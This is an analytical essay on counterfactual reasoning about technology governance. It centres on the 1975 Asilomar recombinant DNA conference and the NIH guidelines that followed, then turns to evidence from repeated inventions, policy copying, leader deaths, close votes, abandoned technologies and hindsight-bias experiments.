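In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The course's instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. In January 1973 he brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier conference, on the risks of tumour viruses.

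At the Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their letter. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study. In July 1974 his group asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The group also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

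The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. The participants agreed to take graded precautions in most experiments and to postpone a few. On 28 February, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the participants' provisional statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned the research for three months and then for three more. It also created a review board with a majority of non-scientists. Several members of Congress wanted to restrict or prohibit the research, but no bill became law. The NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. It later exempted some types of experiment and left more reviews to others, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

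### The moratorium letter

Of these decisions, the call for a moratorium could probably have gone differently most easily. Seven scientists agreed on it in a one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974, where Norton Zinder said that if they "had any guts" they would tell people not to do the experiments. They had no precedent to follow, and some of those involved opposed any restriction on research on principle. The virologist David Baltimore later said they had asked only for caution about a third kind of experiment, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because a call to stop it would have been harder to get accepted. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter calling for the moratorium and demanded an end to it seven months later. A slightly different group could easily have written a letter that asked for a study without a pause.

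Scientists universally observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it, according to Grace (2015), whose study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference*, draws on interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. A milder request might not have worked as well. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless recipients promised to take precautions. The NIH adopted his idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers did not keep to it.

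The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months. The letter mattered more because it led to official action. On the day Berg announced it, the director of the NIH promised to act promptly on its recommendations. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond, and a French government agency created two committees and applied a similar moratorium to the grants it reviewed.

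### The containment rules

The February meeting could have failed. The organisers stayed up through the last night to draft a statement, and decided not to allow a vote because they expected to lose it. One of them, the biologist Sydney Brenner, then forced a vote on the first point, and in the end only four or five people opposed the whole statement. The participants agreed less than that margin suggests. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with Boyer, said that people who disagreed were afraid to speak. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues.

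Luck also helped the organisers. The immunologist Niels Jerne apparently missed the meeting because of illness, and *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* suggests he might have strengthened the opposition to any declaration. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that if the news had spread, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

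But a lost vote would probably not have prevented the rules. The Academy had asked the organisers for their own recommendations, which they could have submitted without the participants' approval. The NIH committee was also about to start work. *Spineless. Again*, Wain-Hobson's post on a campaign group's blog, quotes an email in which the historian Susan Wright goes further. She thinks the organisers designed the meeting to support a decision the NIH had already made to develop voluntary controls. An email is weak evidence of what the organisers intended, but the dates support her claim about the NIH's decision.

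European work could also have replaced the Asilomar meeting. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. However, the British and French committees were responding to the moratorium letter and might never have existed without it. The table gives rough guesses at how much this matters.

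| Change to history | What would still have been in place | Chance of NIH rules by the end of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers cancel the February 1975 meeting | The new NIH committee, the British and French reviews, widespread worry among scientists | 95% |
| Berg's group publishes no letter in July 1974 | The Academy's interest, an older NIH committee on biohazards in its own laboratories | 60% |
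| The Gordon Conference sends no letter in 1973 | The older NIH committee, individual critics such as Pollack and Lewis | 40% |

The meeting had more influence on the content of the rules. Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but he persuaded many people to take it up, and some of them worked late that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes. A long report by one of the conference's working groups became a template for the NIH committee. When the committee drafted weaker rules in July 1975, 48 biologists protested that it had substantially lowered the standards the scientific community thought necessary. That complaint would have been harder to make if scientists had not recently agreed on a set of standards.

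The strictest requirements lasted less than four years, but the institutions lasted much longer. The NIH committee was still meeting decades later, although it had turned mainly to gene therapy. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the conference's biosafety protocols are still in force in the United States, while Grace says that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. Both can be true, because researchers may still have to classify and register experiments that the rules no longer prevent.

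### Accidents

Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA, with no documented harm to public health. The rules deserve little credit for this. Cells and microbes take up foreign DNA all the time in nature, and the changes scientists make to a microbe usually leave it less able to survive, so there would almost certainly have been no epidemic even without the conference.

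A smaller claim, that the conference made laboratory work safer, is more plausible. Biochemists who had moved into the field were sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of bacteria down the drain. Berg and Church both told Grace that the conference had led to better physical precautions, which also protected people from natural pathogens. The 1973 conference and the National Cancer Institute's guidelines for tumour viruses were already leading to safer practice, so these habits might have improved anyway, but probably more slowly.

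Grace also considers whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Church and his colleagues later tested some of the weakened bacteria and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of burst ordinary *E. coli*. Even precautions that halved the rate of escape might not have been enough. If a dangerous organism would otherwise have escaped once a month on average, the chance of at least one escape in a year would still have exceeded 99 per cent. Such precautions would have halved the harm from an organism that caused stomach aches, but only delayed one that could start a deadly pandemic.

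The evidence that the hazard was small shows that the precautions had little value in preventing disasters, but it does not show how easily the decision to take them could have gone the other way. The seven scientists at MIT chose on the basis of what they knew in 1974. If a recombinant organism had killed thousands of people in 1980, their letter would now look far more valuable, but it would have been just as easy for them to say nothing in 1974. The true size of the hazard is also irrelevant to whether the NIH would have written rules without the meeting, because its officials were responding to what people feared at the time. It affects a counterfactual only once it could have changed events, as it does when the outcome in question is an accident.

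The decision could have been reasonable even if the hazard was small. Berg recalled that his committee's members believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero. Suppose they had put the chance of an organism that would kill 10,000 people at 1 per cent, and expected the rules to halve that chance. The rules would then have saved 50 lives on average, even though they would most likely have saved nobody. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, wants people judging Asilomar to ignore both the absence of accidents and the later benefits of the technology. This is fair when judging whether the scientists chose sensibly, but not when judging what they achieved.

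It is less clear whether they could have known better. Anderson complained that hardly anyone at the conference had experience with pathogens, and called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". He and a colleague presented evidence there that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. The debate moved too fast for people to absorb this kind of evidence, and scientists didn't dismiss the fear that the strain might become a dangerous pathogen until another conference, at Falmouth in 1977. If Berg had invited more specialists in infectious disease, the NIH might have relaxed its rules a year or two sooner.

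### Congress

*Pathogen Security* expresses a common view of the conference: "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." Many participants did have this aim. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin, who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, told the scientists that they could be liable for injuries and that the Secretary of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Several attendees thought his talk made them more willing to accept rules. The fear of restrictions was realistic, since the government had barred federally funded research on fetuses in 1974.

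However, the bills in Congress came after the conference, and the scientists had helped to cause them by publicising the danger. Fredrickson describes years of angry hearings, lawsuits and town meetings after the agreement. If Berg and his colleagues had kept quiet, Congress might have been less likely to consider a law but more likely to pass one if it did. If, for example, their actions raised the chance of a serious attempt at legislation from 30 to 90 per cent and lowered the chance that it would succeed from 60 to 20 per cent, the overall chance of a law would have been 18 per cent either way.

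There is a stronger case that the February meeting changed the outcome than that the whole campaign did. The moratorium letter had already alarmed the public, and 16 journalists attended the meeting. If the scientists had left without an agreement, they would have found it much harder to argue that Congress should leave the matter to them.

Berg himself attributes the bills' failure mostly to money. He recalled that opinion in Congress changed when the biotechnology company Genentech was founded and first sold shares. Genentech was founded in 1976, so the prospect of an industry could have influenced Congress, but it did not sell shares to the public until 1980, after the main bills had failed. Prominent scientists had also testified against the bills, the evidence of danger was weakening, and the NIH guidelines gave members of Congress a reason to think that someone was already overseeing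 the research. Given so many causes, the bills would probably have failed without the conference.

The lack of a federal law lasted, but it did not leave scientists entirely in control. Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, though Baltimore told Grace that all of them did. But Yi notes that a university laboratory broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Local governments also stepped in. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the regulations from the Cambridge dispute helped the biotechnology industry to operate in Greater Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. If publicity from the conference helped cause the dispute, this is one of the conference's more durable effects, though nobody at Asilomar had planned it.

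### The narrow agenda

At the opening session Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had good reason to think a wider debate would prevent agreement in three and a half days, but they had other options. One working group called in its report for a treaty against the military use of altered microbes. Members of the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for a longer moratorium and a role for the public, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Berg had reportedly invited one of the letter's signatories, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who did not attend.

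A debate about weapons would probably not have changed much. Cobb points out that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Including the public might have made more difference. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that after the conference, American debate moved away from the ethics of altering human beings and towards laboratory accidents and the regulation of research. The technology would have caused some of this shift anyway, because laboratories could already alter bacteria but not people. But the organisers decided who could speak in the most publicised discussion of the subject, and they could have invited public health officials or environmental groups. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who made this criticism in 1982, admitted that inviting them would have risked losing control of the issues.

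### A model or a legend

The February meeting mattered more to Asilomar's reputation than to the NIH guidelines. If the NIH committee had written them without the meeting, few people outside biology would remember them, and nobody would propose "another Asilomar" for a new technology.

Admirers of the conference think its example is worth following. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. Berg believes that the scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Critics reply that people remember a simpler event than the one that took place. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the remembered version "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth that distracts from the question of who should decide how to use gene editing. *Taking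 responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), published in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that the conference's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation, which may have won public acquiescence at first but eventually produced distrust.

Hurlbut's claim is itself a counterfactual and is difficult to support. Americans already had reasons to distrust scientists in the early 1970s, including the Vietnam War and environmental damage from pesticides. A process that included more of the public might have earned more trust, but it might also have ended in a public quarrel. The Cambridge review board, made up mostly of non-scientists, offers some support for Hurlbut because it dealt with the same subject and research in the city went on to flourish.

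Even admirers doubt that the model works everywhere. Berg and Baltimore both said that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that similar efforts on embryonic stem cells failed because people disagreed about religion and ethics. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. The NIH also supplied more than 90 per cent of the research money, by Baltimore's estimate, so it could make the rules a condition of funding. That power mattered more than the meeting itself, and a similar meeting without such a funder would lack it.

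In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising, describes three competing stories about the 1975 conference, namely that it was a model of responsibility, that it disrupted science for no reason, and that it was an elitist gathering that shut people out. The organisers tried to answer the charge of elitism by inviting young researchers, social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. The meeting had no single question to settle, and participants published 27 separate "entreaties" rather than attempt a joint declaration. Each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of those present. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, was disappointed that the new meeting had no clear agenda.

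## Comparing cases, repeated inventions and chance events

The guesses about what the NIH would have done without the Asilomar meeting come almost entirely from the records of one episode. Other cases can be used to check them. If people elsewhere reached the same result without the supposed cause, other causes could probably have produced it in the original case too.

### Repeated inventions

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention, 148 of them by the website Heleo's count. Merton (1963) noted that writers of many kinds had been pointing out this pattern for a century and a half.

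*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a bolder hypothesis that Merton, also a sociologist, proposed in 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer. Scientists usually abandon their own attempt when they learn that someone else has published, so a discovery that several people would soon have made may be recorded under one name. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because anyone can explain a lone discovery by supposing that the rivals gave up.

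Lists of repeated discoveries also can't show how common repetition is, because their compilers didn't count discoveries made only once. The lists also omit discoveries that people could have made but didn't. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Someone reading a list compiled in 1700 could not have learned from it that weavers were missing an invention.

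Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates that avoid the first problem. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 per cent of projects would end that way. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every finished protein model in one database, two or more teams had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins.

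Important discoveries attract more competitors. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the engineer Brian Potter listed about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from an accident or an error in an experiment. Potter's count supports a weaker claim than Lemley's, since 85 of the inventions on his list had no known second effort.

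To estimate how long the world would have waited for a missing discovery, Clancy assumes that the chance of somebody else making it stays the same from year to year. The table applies this assumption to three of Clancy's rates. The lowest comes from an upper estimate that 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade, and the highest is a guess for important ideas.

| Chance each year that someone else succeeds | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years | Average wait |
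|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (patents) | 4% | 15% | 125 years |
| 2.5% (ordinary papers) | 12% | 40% | 40 years |
| 10% (important ideas) | 41% | 88% | 10 years |

The average wait measures how long a discoverer's contribution lasts. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, the discovery is close to inevitable within a lifetime, but the person who makes it still brings it forward by a decade on average. The rate may rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers lose interest in the field.

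The Cold War provided a rough test of whether separate groups make the same discoveries, because it kept many Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact became easier, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The Americans had not reproduced that work on their own, although Clancy notes that the most important Soviet results may have crossed the border anyway.

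### Inventions and the rules for using them

Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that major technologies tend to appear eventually, but that people can greatly affect their timing, order and details. The rules for using a technology are even less fixed in advance than these details. For example, doctors in Britain announced the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in July 1978, and Subhash Mukherjee, working separately in Calcutta, reported another that October, so the invention clearly did not depend on a single team. Yet in 1990 Britain passed a law allowing embryo research under licence, while Germany passed one making it a crime.

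Inventors who work on the same problem face the same physics or biology, which pushes them towards similar solutions, but legislators in different countries face different voters, churches, courts and historical memories. The Germans who debated embryo research had the medical crimes of the Nazi period in mind, and the biology of in vitro fertilisation did not determine how much weight that history should carry.

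An invention also has to succeed only once, because other groups can then copy it, whereas a law has to pass separately in every country. Showing that recombinant DNA would have arrived without its inventors therefore does very little to show whether the NIH guidelines would have arrived without the people who drafted them.

### Similar rules in different countries

If several governments adopted similar rules without influencing one another, the rules were probably overdetermined. But governments that copy each other also end up with similar rules, and cases copied from one source amount to a single observation. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of some 350 societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had taken their customs from a common source.

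Dates are the easiest evidence to check. A country cannot have copied a law that did not yet exist, even in draft. Two governments that acted within weeks of each other had little time to copy, but they may both have been responding to the same event, as Britain and France were when they reviewed recombinant DNA.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying, particularly when the shared part is arbitrary. Many countries would have built railways in the nineteenth century whatever their neighbours did, but they would not all have independently chosen to lay rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. That figure spread from George Stephenson's lines in northern England. Editors of ancient manuscripts reason the same way. Two scribes may both have the correct text because each worked from a good source, but if both make the same odd mistake, one of them probably copied the other or both copied a faulty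 text.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is harder to classify. An American government ethics board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984. Spain wrote the same limit into law in 1988, and Canada did in 2004. The British could have read the American report, but the two bodies gave different reasons. The Americans chose the point at which an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb, while the British noted that the first structure that marks out an individual body appears at about fifteen days. This is some evidence that two lines of thought led to the same number, though the Warnock committee might have settled on the number first and found its own reason afterwards. Canada's adoption adds almost nothing to this evidence because the limit was so well known by 2004.

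Governments may also adopt a rule because another government pressures them. Since 1995 the European Union has restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave other countries a reason to pass matching laws. Those laws reflect the influence of the European market, so they are weak evidence of what the other countries would have done by themselves.

Cases linked by copying are still useful, because a foreign model can be a backup cause. Suppose a country adopts a safety rule after a campaign by its own scientists, and its neighbours already have the same rule. If the campaign had failed, the government might have copied the neighbours a few years later, so the campaign made less difference at home than it seemed to. But if the neighbours had copied the rule from this country, there would have been no model to copy without the campaign, which therefore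 mattered more than it seemed to. This is reason enough to find out who copied whom. The same question arises with American state laws on AI, whose drafters can read one another's bills.

### Leaders who died in office

Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely isolates one cause, but a chance event occasionally does. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied whether national leaders affect economic growth. They could not just compare growth under different leaders, because voters tend to keep leaders in good times and coups are more common in bad ones. They looked instead at leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks or plane crashes, which have little to do with the state of the economy.

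Jones and Olken used records from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 to find 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents and for whom they had enough data. They left out assassinations because conditions in the country may have provoked them. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, and asked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

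Growth did not change on average, because some successors were better and others worse. But the variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher than normal variation in growth would produce. This implies that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

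Jones and Olken detected the effect only in autocracies, where they estimated it at 2.1 points. It was strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. This suggests that replacing one person changes more when few others can block that person's decisions. It fits the history of atomic energy, in which a different ruler in Moscow could have changed more than a different American negotiator.

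To check their method, Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes around the false dates. Economic growth beforehand also did not predict the deaths. But leaders who died in office were eight years older than typical leaders, and the method misses the influence of both leaders when a successor resembles the predecessor. Jones and Olken found strong evidence of changes in monetary policy but no persuasive evidence of changes in trade, public spending or war, and they had no data on rules for technology.

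Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than showing which ones did. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Growth in most countries varies so much from year to year that it is hard to tell a good leader from a lucky one. A historian can therefore use Jones and Olken's result to set a starting probability that a particular autocrat made a difference, but still needs evidence about that autocrat.

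*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same two economists, compares successful and failed attempts to assassinate leaders. Whether an attempt happens may depend on politics, but whether it kills depends largely on accidents. On 8 November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. The paper covers 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. The death of a democratic leader had no such effect, and the results for war were weaker.

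Comparing countries where an autocrat was assassinated with countries where the attempt failed cannot show how much of the difference was caused by the deaths. An autocrat who survives may use the attempt as an excuse to arrest opponents, so the failed attempts could account for some of the difference. Separating the two effects would require a further comparison with similar countries where nobody tried to assassinate the leader.

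### Close votes

Close votes could serve the same purpose for technology policy. A town where 50.5 per cent of voters support a ban on a technology probably resembles a town where 49.5 per cent do. If the towns' policies differ years later, the vote probably caused the difference.

Suppose that 40 towns hold very close referendums on banning the police from using face recognition, and the ban passes in 20 of them. Five years later, 18 of those 20 still have a ban, but so do 8 of the 20 where it failed, because their councils passed one anyway. Winning the vote raised the chance of having a ban by 50 points, from 40 to 90 per cent. This figure accounts for both backup causes and reversals, which a historian studying a single town could only guess at.

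The method needs many votes, and it measures the effect only in places that were evenly divided. It works better for referendums than for legislatures, where party leaders can arrange a narrow win. Places where a measure narrowly passed would then differ from places where it narrowly failed in how skilful their leaders were.

A single close vote can still show that a decision was open. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Voters rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and the station never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents a reason to vote no even if they had little objection to nuclear power. The vote could easily have gone the other way, but it is less clear that a yes vote would have had a lasting effect.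 After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed its working reactors, and Austrians might have done the same.

### Does competition cancel out individual decisions?

Austria could give up nuclear power without losing a war or falling into poverty. Some technologies bring so much wealth or military strength that refusing them may do a country much more harm. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of how such technologies spread, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In this theory, people try out many technologies and many ways of organising their use. Societies that adopt the more powerful ones conquer their rivals, outgrow them or persuade them to follow. Over time the powerful technologies spread, whatever any one inventor or ruler decides.

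Dafoe thinks competition limits countries' choices about technology only in some settings. In his view, scholars who stress how people shape technology and those who stress how technology shapes people can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Competition leaves few options across many countries and long periods, but a single country may have a great deal of choice over a few years. Competition also constrains a country only when rivals can exploit its refusal of a technology and the advantage is large enough for them to notice.

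Japan's treatment of firearms illustrates the last condition. Maas includes the restrictions of the Tokugawa shogunate, which lasted about 250 years, among his cases of delay. The restrictions fell short of a ban, since the shogunate licensed gunsmiths and many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. But Japan stopped improving its firearms while European armies kept improving theirs. It faced little military competition from abroad in those years. When that competition returned with the arrival of Western warships in the 1850s, Japan's rulers hurried to buy modern weapons, and the restraint soon ended.

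In *No True Scotland*, Maas warns that the argument from competition is prone to survivorship bias. People remember the technologies of the societies that lasted, and may too readily conclude that those technologies are why they lasted. States with advanced technology sometimes fell to rivals without it, as in the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean. If "powerful technology" just means whatever the winners used, the theory is true by definition. A fair test has to identify the technologies that should have spread before looking at which ones did.

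The theory has practical uses for people who build AI. According to the Cosmos Institute, the company Mechanize argues that full automation is inevitable, so those who speed it up are not to blame for its harms. Even if full automation is inevitable, this conclusion does not follow, because an invention that would arrive anyway in ten years may do much more harm, or much more good, if it arrives now.

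### Technologies that people gave up

If competition left no choice, governments and companies would rarely abandon a powerful technology. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which they delayed, avoided or abandoned one. For AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace made a similar but shorter list of technologies that people did not pursue despite incentives to do so.

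A long list of abandoned technologies is weak evidence by itself because nobody knows how many technologies people considered in total, the same problem that weakened Ogburn and Thomas's list. Many of the abandoned ones may also have been useless. To tell restraint from lack of demand, a historian can ask whether anyone was still willing to pay for the technology when work stopped, whether it worked, and whether something else had taken over its purpose.

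| Technology | Evidence that people wanted it | Why they stopped or delayed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | About $1 billion spent over 15 years | A useful aircraft was still remote in 1961, and missiles could reach the same targets | Lack of demand |
| Copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals | A successful American test in 1963 | Communications satellites did the job better | Lack of demand |
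| Taiwanese nuclear weapons | A secret programme that continued into the 1980s | The United States forced Taiwan to close it | Restraint imposed from outside |
| American biological weapons | The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them | Nixon gave them up | Restraint, over weapons of doubtful value |
| Vaccines against group A streptococcus | The bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year | A US rule discouraged development from 1979 to the mid-2000s | Partly restraint |

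One of the better tests available is to see what happens after a restriction is removed. The vaccine, one of Grace's examples, was needed because people were dying, but most of them lived in poor countries and could not have paid much. Two decades after the rule ended, there was still no licensed vaccine, so scientific difficulty and the lack of a profitable market must have mattered too.

Dates can also rule out an explanation. The American operation to make rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail ended in July 1972, but governments did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977. Maas writes that treaties led to the end of Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. The 1977 treaty may have stopped later programmes, but embarrassing press reports and doubt about whether the rainmaking had achieved much are likelier reasons this one ended.

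Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence of restraint, because they were plainly powerful and because we can estimate what share of programmes stopped short of a bomb. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries have built a bomb, so about 70 per cent stopped short. Some of those programmes had barely begun, and many belonged to allies of the United States, which promised to protect them and pressed them not to build weapons. These decisions were therefore far from independent. They also fit Dafoe's condition about scale, since Sweden could do without a bomb but its restraint did nothing to keep the world free of nuclear weapons.

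The survey refutes the strong claim that nobody ever gives up a technology with military or economic value, but it offers less support for the hope that everyone will give one up at once. Maas himself thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development with nothing to sell along the way, or control by a single institution.

### A starting probability for a new case

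Evidence of this kind is most useful before a historian studies the case itself, because it provides starting odds that evidence from the case will then revise. Suppose a health agency issued safety rules for a new technique after a scientific conference, and a historian wants to know whether it would have done so within five years without the conference. The historian should decide what counts as a similar episode before looking up how each one ended, because otherwise it is too easy to leave out the inconvenient ones.

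If there were 12 similar episodes without a conference, and rules followed within five years in 7 of them, the estimated probability of rules without a conference would be 8/14, or 57 per cent. This uses a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases to keep a small sample from producing a probability of 0 or 1.

Suppose that 4 of the 7 agencies had copied an earlier foreign rule, and that the agency in question had none to copy. The historian should leave those four out, because they don't show what an agency does without a foreign rule. That leaves 3 successes in 8 cases, and a starting probability of 4/10, or 40 per cent. If a foreign rule had been available, the historian should instead look at the episodes in which agencies had one.

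Suppose the historian then finds a draft of the rules in the agency's files, dated before anyone had proposed the conference. If such a draft is three times as likely to exist when the agency would have acted anyway as when it would not have, the probability that it would have acted anyway rises from 40 to 67 per cent, or from 57 to 80 per cent with the higher starting figure. But if the 8 episodes were chosen because each agency had already written a draft, this one adds nothing, because the starting probability already takes it into account.

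With three successes in only eight cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to about two in three, and another historian might define similar episodes differently and get another figure. Repeating the calculation with two or three definitions is sensible. If the answer stays above 50 per cent in all of them, the conference probably was not necessary for the rules. Otherwise, the result depends on the choice of comparison, and studying the agency's own files will help more than adding other agencies to the list.

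## How hindsight and theory distort judgments about the past

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. A historian reading an agency's files to find out whether it would have issued rules without a conference already knows that it did issue them. That knowledge can change how likely the rules seem to have been and which documents look important.

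### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), first published in 1975, describes the classic experiments. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the actual one. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, so most were false.

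Fischhoff asked students to estimate how likely each outcome of a war between the British and the Gurkhas had been. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, reading that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its likelihood, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

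The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. This is a problem for process tracing, which depends on judging how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

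Some of the change might be reasonable, because anyone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about their strength. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it. A further 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. These two experiments are better evidence of bias, because the students were supposed to set aside what the outcome had taught them.

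On average, telling students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If historians are affected as much, one who would have given an outcome a 30 per cent chance beforehand will give it about 46 per cent afterwards, and one who now says 80 per cent should consider 67 per cent. Hindsight of this size could make an open decision look fairly settled. The effect was larger for unlikely outcomes, but even the largest, a 3.5-fold increase in the odds, would raise a 5 per cent chance only to 16 per cent, so it could not make a very unlikely event look inevitable.

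Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also found the bias, whether the same people or different people made the judgments before and after learning the outcome. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT lists another failure from 2024, but its summary is worded so similarly that the two may describe the same participants. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary too much to correct historical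 judgments by a fixed amount.

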